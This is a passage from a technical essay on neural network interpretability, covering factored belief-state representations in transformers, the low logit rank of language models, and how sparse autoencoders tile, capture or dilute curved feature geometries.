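A belief about two parts is a *product state* if it has the form $\eta_1\otimes\eta_2$, the list of all products of an entry from $\eta_1$ with an entry from $\eta_2$. Tracking the parts separately loses nothing if the belief starts as a product state and every update keeps it one. In their 2026 study of factored representations, Shai and colleagues call a model *conditionally independent* if the matrix for every token is itself such a product. The update then splits:

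$$(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)\,(T_1\otimes T_2)=\eta_1T_1\otimes\eta_2T_2 .$$

The token's probability splits the same way, so the rescaling step does too. An observer can update their belief about each part with that part's own matrix and ignore the other parts.

The parts can influence one another and still be conditionally independent, provided the influence passes through tokens that the observer sees. For example, the output of one part may select the matrix that the next part uses. The observer can read that output from the token, and so knows which matrix to apply. The parts of such a chain can be correlated in the long run, and then a starting belief equal to the long-run distribution is not a product state. Shai and colleagues note that updates usually bring such beliefs closer to a product state.

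To predict a token, the observer multiplies the forecasts of the parts. A network's output step makes this easy, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \Pr(x_1,x_2)=\log \Pr(x_1)+\log \Pr(x_2).$$

The last layer can add one score for each part's output, and the exponential in the final normalization (the softmax) turns that sum into a product of the corresponding probabilities. Turning a belief into log-probabilities takes a nonlinear step, but the network can do this separately for each part, so it never has to construct the coordinates for combinations of parts.

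### Five parts behind 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues compared the two representations on their process with three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk parts, each of linear dimension three. The process has 433 tokens, including one that only marks the start of a sequence, and their numbering does not reveal the five parts. The main transformer had a residual stream of width 120, too narrow for the 242 coordinates of the joint belief, while a second transformer's stream, at width 480, was more than wide enough.

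The dimension of the activations here is the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of their variance. Separate exact beliefs need 10 components, which is the factored prediction, and the joint belief needs 135. The untrained network needed about 100. Early in training the number dropped below the factored prediction, then it settled at about 10 or 11. The wider network also ended up close to the factored prediction, so limited width can't be the whole explanation for the low dimension.

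To locate the parts, the researchers varied the outputs of one part while keeping those of the other four fixed, and looked at which directions of the activations changed. The dimensions they found for the five parts added up to 14, while all five sets of activations together spanned 12. These numbers are close, so the parts share few directions, but this doesn't establish that the directions of different parts are at right angles, since two lines at a small angle also span two dimensions. A separate measure of overlap that does address the angles fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two components of each part, which contain most of the belief geometry.

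Even the network's embedding matrix, which maps input tokens to vectors, splits into parts. After training, it has about 12 non-negligible singular values. This matches the number of dimensions needed to encode each output separately, with two for each three-valued output and three for each four-valued one.

The same arithmetic weakens the main result. A part with $k$ outputs contributes $k-1$ directions to the logits, so the exact logits for all 432 tokens vary in only 12 directions. The measurement used the activations after the last transformer block, which only need to determine those logits. A network that predicts well and discards everything else by that point would show roughly the factored number of dimensions, no matter how its earlier layers stored the belief. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, the odds of each part's next output also determine the belief about it, so the experiment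 doesn't test whether the network separates information needed only for later tokens.

Recurrent networks avoid part of this problem because their hidden state has to carry the belief forward. A plain recurrent network with two layers of width 32 has 64 numbers in its hidden state, about a quarter of the number of coordinates in the joint belief. A linear map from its activations still recovered the geometry of all five parts, and 10 components accounted for about 95% of the variance. At width 64, reaching 95% took about 16 components. A network of width 256, which could hold the joint belief, also ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. LSTMs spread their activations over somewhat more dimensions, even at width 32.

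### Parts that an observer cannot separate

The transformer also separated parts that depend on one another. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five processes in a chain, so that each process's output selected the settings of the next. The activations again settled at 10 dimensions, and a linear map recovered the belief about each part. In theory, separate beliefs are still exact in this case.

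A third experiment made exact separation impossible by passing the tokens through a noisy channel. With probability $\varepsilon$, the channel replaces the true token with a random one. To see why this correlates beliefs about independent parts, imagine two hidden coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails. A display shows both faces correctly half the time and a random pair otherwise. Suppose it reads "heads, heads". The correct belief is then

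| Hidden faces | Correct belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Heads, tails | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Each coin has a 0.75 probability of being heads. But if the first coin turns out to be tails, the display must have been wrong, so the second coin's probability of heads drops to 0.5. Keeping a separate belief about each coin would leave it at 0.75, because separate beliefs lose the information that the two readings are either both reliable or both noise.

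Shai and colleagues trained transformers with noise levels up to $\varepsilon=0.5$. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With little noise they stayed near that number, and even at $\varepsilon=0.2$ they ended up close to it. With more noise they later spread into additional dimensions as the loss kept falling. The networks therefore learned the lower-dimensional, lossy representation first and added information about correlations when that improved prediction enough.

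Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts, but the learning order could have a simpler cause. If separate forecasts provide most of the available improvement, gradient descent would probably learn them before the correlations even without a preference for factoring. An experiment in which correlations matter more to the loss than the individual forecasts could help distinguish these explanations.

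### Agents that react to one another

The parts of the five-part process influence each other in one direction at most. Ehrlich and colleagues extend the theory to agents in a feedback loop, where each agent's output is the next agent's input. Each agent is a random automaton with hidden states, and the network receives all the agents' outputs. The token matrices still split into one factor per agent, but one agent's factor must also include its latest output, because that output affects the other agent before the observer sees it.

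For an agent with $r$ states and another with $s$ states and $k$ possible outputs, tracking them separately takes at most $r+sk-2$ free coordinates, and tracking them jointly takes at most $rsk-1$. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as a loop between two such agents. But those agents may need enormous memories, and tracking them separately saves coordinates only when they are small, so a decomposition doesn't guarantee a saving.

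Their largest experiment imitates the game of telephone, with $N$ agents in a ring, each passing its output to the next. Every agent has three states and three outputs, so the bounds are

$$8N\ \text{coordinates separately},\qquad 9^N-1\ \text{jointly}.$$

For five agents, this is 40 dimensions when the agents are represented separately and 59,048 when they are represented jointly. Both numbers are higher than necessary, because an agent's output depends only on its input and the state it arrives in. This restricts its beliefs to six of the nine dimensions, so $N$ agents need at most $5N$ coordinates separately and $6^N-1$ jointly, a gap that is still exponential in $N$.

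Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers of width 120 on rings of two to five agents. At the 95% threshold, the exact joint beliefs need 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents. The exact separate beliefs need far fewer, about a tenth as many at five agents, and the networks' counts stayed within one component of these. The networks lost little accuracy, with final prediction losses within about 0.005 nats of the optimum.

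Another type of agent, based on a two-state process named fractal2, shows why $8N$ is only an upper limit. Its beliefs fill just a small part of the space available to them. With five of these agents, the networks used fewer dimensions than even the factored coordinate count.

### Changing one agent's belief

Ehrlich and colleagues then changed the belief about one agent inside the network, a procedure they call *belief patching*. They fitted a linear map from the exact beliefs to the activations,

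$$h\approx c+\sum_f E_f\,b_f ,$$

where $b_f$ is the belief about agent $f$. To replace $b_f$ with a belief $b'_f$ taken from another sequence, they added $E_f(b'_f-b_f)$ to the activations. This is the reverse of a probe. Fitting in this direction was crucial, because probes sometimes relied on the kind of ineffective low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues found on Mess3.

If the network multiplies separate forecasts, the edit should change one factor of the prediction and leave the other unchanged. For a loop of one Mess3 agent and one fractal2 agent, patching closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited output and the exact prediction for the new combination of beliefs. When the edit went only halfway from the old beliefs to the new ones, the output was at least 16 times closer, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the exact intermediate prediction than to the prediction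 at either endpoint. This makes it unlikely that the network simply switches between memorized answers.

Patching failed in loops containing an agent based on the simple non-unifilar source. It closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, and in the fourth it left the output farther from the target than no edit at all. Ehrlich and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that this source can never emit two 1s in a row. The ideal logit for the second 1 is minus infinity, and a linear edit to the belief cannot reproduce such a steep change.

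The successful edits were made after the last transformer block. They show that the output step uses the separate beliefs and combines them correctly, even in combinations that no real sequence produces. Edits this late cannot show how earlier layers update those beliefs from token to token.

### Less information, more dimensions

Hiding some outputs can increase the memory needed to predict the rest. If the observer sees the output $y$ of one agent but not the output $x$ of the other, the update has to add up all the possibilities for $x$:

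$$\sum_x T^{(y|x)}\otimes U^{(x|y)} .$$

A sum of products is generally not a product. The observer no longer knows what passed between the agents, so its beliefs about them become correlated, and tracking each agent separately loses information.

Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with two agents of five states each. For each of five random versions of the loop, they trained three networks: one on both outputs, one on $x$ alone and one on $y$ alone. The table gives the number of components needed for the exact beliefs in one version and the average number for the trained networks.

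| Visible outputs | Exact beliefs, 95% | Networks, 95% | Networks, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 16 | 5.8 |
| Only $x$ | 22 | 28 | 6.4 |
| Only $y$ | 22 | 27 | 6.2 |

At the 95% threshold, the network with a hidden output used more dimensions than the one that saw both outputs in all ten comparisons. At 80% there was no consistent difference, so the effect lies entirely in directions with little variance. The networks that saw both outputs used between 10 and 21 dimensions, depending on the version, although the exact beliefs always occupied 8. Principal component analysis is therefore evidently counting some dimensions that don't represent beliefs.

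Ehrlich and colleagues warn that measures based on variance also cannot count features in superposition. Eight features arranged as an octagon have rank two, as would eighty features in the same plane. A 95% cut-off can miss directions with little variance. The joint belief of the five-part process has 242 coordinates, but 135 components are enough to reach the threshold, so the other 107 dimensions together account for less than 5% of its variance. A network could keep some information about correlations in directions with similarly low variance and still appear fully factored.

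### Logit rank in language models

Researchers have no exact beliefs for English text to compare with a language model's activations, but they can look for low-dimensional structure in the model's outputs. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) do this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, using a table like the one that defines linear dimension, except that its entries are log probabilities.

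The *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each combination of a future $f$ and a next token $z$. Its entry is the logit of $z$ after the model has read $h$ and then $f$, minus the average over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$L(z\mid hf)=\log\Pr(z\mid hf)-\frac1V\sum_{z'}\log\Pr(z'\mid hf).$$

The *logit rank* is the largest rank that such a matrix can have for any choice of histories and futures.

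When the parts of a process are independent, each entry of the logit matrix is a sum with one term per part, so the matrix's rank is at most the sum of the parts' ranks. In a table of probabilities, the ranks multiply instead. For example, ten independent perturbed coins, with all ten faces combined into one token, have a linear dimension of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ but a logit rank of 11. The history matters only in the columns where the future is empty, because in the other columns the last faces in the future determine the forecast. Each coin contributes one direction to the empty-future columns, and all the rows share one more direction for the remaining columns.

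Logit rank can also exceed linear dimension. The simple non-unifilar source has linear dimension two but infinite logit rank. If a history ends in a 1 followed by $n$ zeros and the future begins with $k$ zeros, the odds that the next symbol is a 1 rather than a 0 are $(n+k)$ to $(n+k+2)$. A table whose entries depend only on $n+k$ has finite rank only if they follow a linear recurrence. The logarithms of these odds shrink in proportion to $1/(n+k)$, which no such recurrence allows. A matrix of low rank may still approximate the table of log odds closely.

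Golowich and colleagues prove that a model of fixed-length sequences has logit rank at most $d$ exactly when an *input-switched affine network* with $d$ hidden dimensions can produce it. In this recurrent network, the latest token selects a matrix that multiplies the hidden state, and a softmax of another linear map of the state gives the next-token probabilities. The matrices may differ between positions in the sequence. A GHMM also updates its vector with one matrix per token, but its probabilities are linear in the vector. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so any choice of matrices defines a valid process, which isn't true of a GHMM. However, the network can't give any token a probability of exactly zero.

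Combining rows also means something different in the two tables. Suppose one history gives a token odds of 90:10 and another gives it 50:50. Averaging their rows in the table of probabilities gives odds of 70:30, the forecast of an observer who considers both histories equally likely, while averaging their rows in the logit matrix gives 75:25.

### How low the measured rank is

A language model computes its next-token logits by a linear map from its last layer, so the rank of the matrix can't exceed the width of that layer when the future is empty. The width places no useful limit on the rank of the extended matrix. Even if the last layer had a single dimension, its value after $h$ and $f$ could depend on them in any way, and the table of these values could have a rank that grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

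Golowich and colleagues measured parts of the matrix for several open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and other sources. They found no definite rank at which the singular values stop. Apart from the largest one, the singular values fall roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha\approx0.536$ for OLMo-7b. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes. When $\alpha$ is below 1/2, as in an untrained OLMo-1b (0.374), the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

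But an exponent so close to 1/2 makes "low rank" a weak description. The relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation falls as $r^{1/2-\alpha}$, which here is $r^{-0.036}$. If this law held exactly, halving the error would take more than 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues report that the fitted exponent tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows, so it might not stay above 1/2 for the full matrix.

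Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measures the average absolute error of the logits instead. For OLMo2-1b and ranks from 5 to 500, this error falls approximately as $r^{-0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank a hundredfold reduces the error by only about 37%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times the rank.

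The structure is nevertheless strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues took a target prompt and found weights for 40,000 unrelated histories such that the weighted sum of their logits approximates the target's. They then generated a continuation by running the model on each unrelated history followed by the text generated so far, and combining the logits with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, this came closer to the model's own predictions than running the model on only the last five tokens. When they fitted the weights to next-token logits alone, the first token was good but the text soon deteriorated. The relations between histories therefore extend well beyond the next token. However, finding the weights required running the model on the target prompt with other futures.

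The method still beat the simpler alternatives when the histories and futures used for the fit were random sequences of tokens, although its errors were larger. This suggests that the linear relations are properties of the histories and depend little on the futures used to measure them.

In the follow-up, Golowich and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any model of approximately low logit rank from its logits on chosen inputs. The guarantee requires the error to fall as a high power of $1/r$, much faster than the measured $r^{-0.1}$. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to the small story-writing model TinyStories-8M, produced a model of rank 4,000 that writes mostly readable story openings.

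During the training of OLMo-1b, the error of a low-rank approximation to its logit matrix drops early and then slowly rises again. The transformers on the noisy channel similarly compressed their activations first and then expanded them. This similarity doesn't establish that language models also begin with separate parts and add correlations later, because any input-switched affine network with a small hidden state has low logit rank, whether or not its state splits into parts. The logit matrix also contains only outputs, so its rank doesn't show how many dimensions a language model uses internally.

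## What this means for counting and interpreting features

Interpretability researchers usually want to count what is inside a network, which requires a unit. The theory of belief states provides several: the hidden states of the smallest generator, the causal states, the free coordinates of the belief, and the factors the belief splits into. Most researchers instead count the directions in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

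| Unit | Perturbed coin | Mess3 | Bloch Walk | Five-part process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the smallest HMM | 2 | 3 | no finite HMM | no finite HMM |
| Causal states | 2 | infinitely many | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| Free coordinates, one joint belief | 1 | 2 | 2 | 242 |
| Free coordinates, separate beliefs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Factors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dictionary directions | no fixed number | no fixed number | no fixed number | no fixed number |

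Shai and colleagues built the five-part process from three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk parts. No finite HMM can generate the whole process. Such an HMM would also generate each part if one ignored the other outputs, and no finite HMM generates a Bloch Walk. The factor count assumes the process is split as far as possible. Someone who treated two of the parts as one would count four factors and 14 coordinates, and would predict just as well.

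### Sparse autoencoders and their assumption

An SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form:

$$f=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}f+b^{\text{dec}},$$

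where $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda S(f)$, and the penalty $S$ grows with the number or the size of the active entries. Each entry of $f$ is called a *latent*, and its column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many latents it has. For one layer of the small language model GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

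Simplex explains this design by imagining a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own perpendicular direction, and with few features active at once. The real network packs these directions into fewer dimensions, as in the toy model of superposition, and an SAE with enough latents should separate them again.

Belief coordinates don't fit this picture well. A feature like "this text is in French" is absent from most inputs, but a belief about a part of the process exists at every token. In the five-part process, all ten coordinates can vary at every position, so they aren't sparse. Extra width also wouldn't make the beliefs about one part orthogonal. Shai and colleagues conclude that this "invalidates" the assumption that concepts would be orthogonal if there were enough dimensions. They add that it may explain why other researchers had found some SAE latents in language models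 to be active most of the time.

That conclusion is fair for the toy processes, but an SAE could still be useful on them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE which reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its latents. Its usefulness then depends on whether anyone can find that geometry.

The number of features is ambiguous even for the perturbed coin. Suppose its activations sit at just two points, a distance $2r$ apart, and every latent's direction has length one. If the constant $b^{\text{dec}}$ lies at the point for tails, the SAE needs only one latent, which takes the value $2r$ after heads. If the constant lies midway between the points, the SAE needs two latents, one per face, and each takes the value $r$ after its own face. A penalty on the sum of the latents' values averages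 $r$ in both cases, so the SAE can represent one bit of memory as either one feature or two with the same average penalty.

### Tiles on a circle

When the geometry is continuous, the number of features counted depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on the points of a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, and each fired only on its own arc. Researchers call this *tiling*.

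An idealised version shows why more tiles lower the loss. Take $n$ directions of length one, evenly spaced, and write each point of the circle as a positive combination of the two nearest directions. The two coefficients add up to 1 when the point lies exactly on a direction and to more than 1 in between. Their average sum is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Every extra tile saves a little on the sparsity penalty, though the saving soon becomes tiny. (A real encoder can only approximate these coefficients when $n$ is large.) It would be odd to say that the circle has 24 features because someone bought a dictionary with 24 entries.

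Whether SAEs tile a belief geometry in this way probably depends on its shape. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs did not tile, and the loss stopped improving early. The Mess3 fractal and the Bloch disc both have points at many distances from the centre, so SAEs may be less likely to tile them.

For Bloch Walk, though, this changes with the length of the context. Let $r$ be the distance of the belief from the centre of the disc. Each token multiplies $1-r^2$ by $(0.2404/p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the observer had given that token. This typically reduces $1-r^2$ by about a tenth. After eight tokens a typical belief is about 0.7 of the way to the rim, and after a hundred nearly all beliefs are so close to the rim that they form a circle. An SAE trained on long contexts would therefore be fitting a circle, the shape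 that encourages tiling, but nobody seems to have tried this.

There is some direct evidence from short contexts. Levinson trained SAEs with 256 latents on a process of this kind with five factors, using contexts of 16 tokens, and plotted where individual latents fire. One fired near a corner of each Mess3 triangle and at the centre of the Bloch discs. Another fired near the other corners and along the rims of the discs. These latents do tile the belief geometry, but each responds to several factors at once.

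Tiles can also crowd out other features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an SAE shares out $N$ latents so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, so if all features are like that, the SAE finds the $N$ most common ones. A curved feature can keep absorbing latents as long as one more tile on it saves more than the next rare feature would. In one simulation only the most common feature was curved, and its loss fell slowly with the number of tiles. An SAE with 100 million latents then found just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the frequencies or the shapes of the features in a real network. They consider the result with varying distance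 arguably their most important one, and it points the other way.

### What SAEs do with curves in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues describe an alternative to tiling that they call *capture*, in which a small fixed group of SAE latents is active everywhere on the shape and serves as its coordinates. Two or three latents could capture the Bloch disc. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, SAEs came closest to capture when about four latents were active at a time.

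Researchers found smooth curves and surfaces in the language model Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week. They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), with 64 to 256 active latents, and found that the number of latents needed to rebuild each shape was well above the shape's dimension. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that represent the decade. Many of these latents overlap and repeat one another, a mixture of capture and tiling which they call *dilution*.

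This makes individual latents hard to read. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE splits the curve into 23 latents. It would be hard to guess that they concern rhyme from their automatic labels, which include words beginning with "Hor", party names in legal opinions and descriptions of right triangles.

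### Larger dictionaries do not settle the matter

Leask and colleagues tested whether the right features appear once the dictionary is big enough. They asked whether SAE latents are *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

One experiment tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Another experiment tested whether latents break down further by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

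The sparsity penalty itself encourages an SAE to learn latents that combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE can learn one latent for each colour and shape and use two at a time, for a penalty of 2. Or it can learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use one at a time, for a penalty of $\sqrt2$. If the SAE has enough latents, the penalty favours the combinations.

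The same arithmetic works against factored representations. Suppose an SAE uses three tiles to cover the belief about each of five parts. It could have 15 latents with five active at a time, or a separate latent for each of the $3^5=243$ combinations with one active at a time. For perpendicular directions of equal length, the penalty is 5 in the first case and about 2.24 in the second. So even if a network keeps its beliefs about the parts separate, the penalty favors combining them when the SAE is large enough.

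### The data do not pick out basic features

A researcher could skip the dictionary and look at the belief geometry directly. Every point in a triangle is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, so the corners look like natural basic features. For example, after observing one a, the Mess3 belief is 85% state 1 and 7.5% each of the other two, and no other mixture of the three states gives that point.

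The Bloch disc has no corners, and the uniqueness disappears with them. In coordinates $(x,z)$, its centre is

$$(0,0)=\tfrac12(0,1)+\tfrac12(0,-1)=\tfrac12(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,0).$$

The centre of the disk is a half-and-half mixture of +z and −z, and also of +x and −x. Every other point inside the rim also has infinitely many decompositions, as Riechers and colleagues note for qubits in general, because each straight line through the point meets the rim at two points that can be mixed to produce it. All the mixtures that give the same point assign the same probability to every future, so no amount of data could distinguish between them.

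The tokens also give no reason to prefer one interpretation over another. The label "evidence for another 0" for +z would be wrong one token later, because a 2 reverses what an earlier 0 predicts.

The usual HMM for Mess3 defines the hidden state as the one that emitted the latest token. We could equally use the state that will emit the next token, which gives another three-state HMM of the same process. After one a, the belief in state 1 is then 0.77 instead of 0.85. In the first model's coordinates, the first corner of the second model's triangle lies outside the first triangle, at about (1.118, −0.059, −0.059). The fractal is the same in both models, up to a change of scale, but the triangle around it is a different size. So a mixture is unique only after someone has chosen the corners, and the data don't fully determine that choice.

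The data determine the arrangement of the beliefs up to a linear map, as Monràs and Winter proved. They also determine the eigenvalues of each token's matrix and the predictions for each belief. Interventions therefore have a definite meaning even when features do not. For example, moving a Bloch Walk belief from the centre of the disc to the top should raise the probability of a 0 from 25% to 32%, however the directions are labelled.

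Bhalla and colleagues use the same idea to explain a common complaint about SAEs, that two training runs on the same activations yield different dictionaries. If the underlying object is a curve or a disc, many tilings describe it equally well, so there's no reason to expect two runs to produce the same one.

### Steering along curves

If the geometry matters, an edit that follows it should work better than one that ignores it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop. They then moved the activations from one day to another, either along the loop or in a straight line, and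 recorded the output probabilities on the way.

Along the loop, the probability passed from each day to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs differed from those the model produces without edits. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, paths along the curve stayed on average 2.8 times closer to normal outputs than straight paths did.

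Straight-line edits can still work when the belief region is flat, because the point halfway between two beliefs is then itself a belief. The halfway edits of Ehrlich and colleagues worked in this case. The score also penalises some outputs that could be legitimate. A model that is unsure whether the answer is Monday or Thursday should give each half the probability, but the score counts this output as unnatural because the questions never create that kind of doubt. This can't be the whole explanation, because near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together got more probability than any single answer, which wouldn't happen if the model were only unsure between two days.

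### Looking for beliefs in Gemma

These results leave open whether language models hold belief geometries about anything in ordinary text. Levinson searched for them in Gemma-2-9B, starting from a public SAE with 16,384 latents. Using the same clustering and fitting as on the five-part process, Levinson found 13 candidate groups, each with a shape of three or more corners. Three of the random groups of latents screened the same way for comparison also passed.

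Tiling is the obvious source of false positives. Latents that each cover one region of some variable will also spread out into a triangle, even if the network never represents a mixture. To test for this, Levinson compared two predictors of the log-probabilities of 50 next tokens, one using the position in the fitted shape and the other using the best single latent in the group. If the latents are only tiles, the best latent should predict as well as the position.

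In five of the 13 groups, the position did better than a single latent, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape. None of the random groups showed this in the rows of the results table, although the table's caption mentions one that passed. The comparison favors the belief interpretation, because a position in a triangle has two free coordinates and a latent has only one. The position could therefore do better just by containing more information. A fairer comparison would use the best pair of latents.

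A second test steered the model toward a corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed matched the corner's description. Only one group, with six latents, did well on both tests. Its corners seem to represent the third, first and second person. Near the corners, the position was a better predictor than the best latent for 98% of the tokens, with a mean R² of 0.269 against 0.217. The group's steering score of 0.419 was the highest, but a random group reached 0.358.

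This group failed the prediction test in the interior, where the position had a mean R² of about zero, compared with 0.093 for the best latent. This result is more serious because a belief is most clearly a mixture in the interior. The second-person corner is also doubtful. Most of the samples near a corner are near that one, but the judging model could hardly ever recognise its supposed content, even in unsteered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. They show that the search can find candidates, but it's not clear that any of them is a belief.

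### A planted variable

Nobody knows the correct belief for real text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a hidden variable. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at each token. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because the steering left no trace except in the visible text, one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer who knows the teacher would believe about the active direction.

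A transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained from scratch on the documents. A linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The probe's most likely state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

Much of this result doesn't depend on the ring. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. It had learned to recognise the eight directions, which is nearly enough after several tokens. The difference of 0.08 is attributable to knowledge of the ring. As expected, it disappeared before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

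Jerpelea also looked at how the network arranges the eight states themselves, as distinct from the beliefs about them. The average activations for the states formed a ring at first, but averaging can produce a ring by itself, because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When only the tokens before the first switch were used, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. A circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the correct order did not stand out.

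The 38% is only about nine percentage points above the average over all orders. That average is 2/7, or 29%, because eight points vary in seven dimensions around their mean and a circle uses two of them. The effect is small, though unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is still useful for understanding why directions overlap. The ring network and the control received the same eight features for equally long stretches, and only the rules for switching differed, so comparing them comes close to changing the forecasts without changing the features. The arrangement of the directions at least partly followed the forecasts, which packing features into limited space would not explain. But Jerpelea did not intervene on the network, so we don't know whether it uses this arrangement.

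### Sparse directions in practice

People who use SAEs can reasonably reply that a tool can work without finding the true units. Jerpelea's experiment supports this. Steering along a single SAE direction changed the text so specifically that an ideal observer could name the active direction three times out of four, although the eight directions were selected because they affected the output, so they aren't typical. Bhalla and colleagues cite others who used SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. Goodfire calls linear models "surprisingly powerful" and values SAEs because they can break a large model into pieces without labelled examples.

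Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for detecting or steering something in particular, but it's less help in working out how many things a network represents, since the answer then depends on the task.

Counting groups of latents looks more promising than counting single latents. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by how they fire, using a statistical model that estimates whether two latents tend to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other latents. On one SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. In a small comparison with three concepts, grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not produce the right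 groups. Levinson's search also relied on directions, though it used shared subspaces instead of pairwise similarity, so it may have missed candidates that firing patterns would reveal.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct. They also ran the full search on only one dictionary. It would be easy enough to check whether the number of groups stays the same as the dictionary grows. If it does, it would be a much better count of features than the number of latents.
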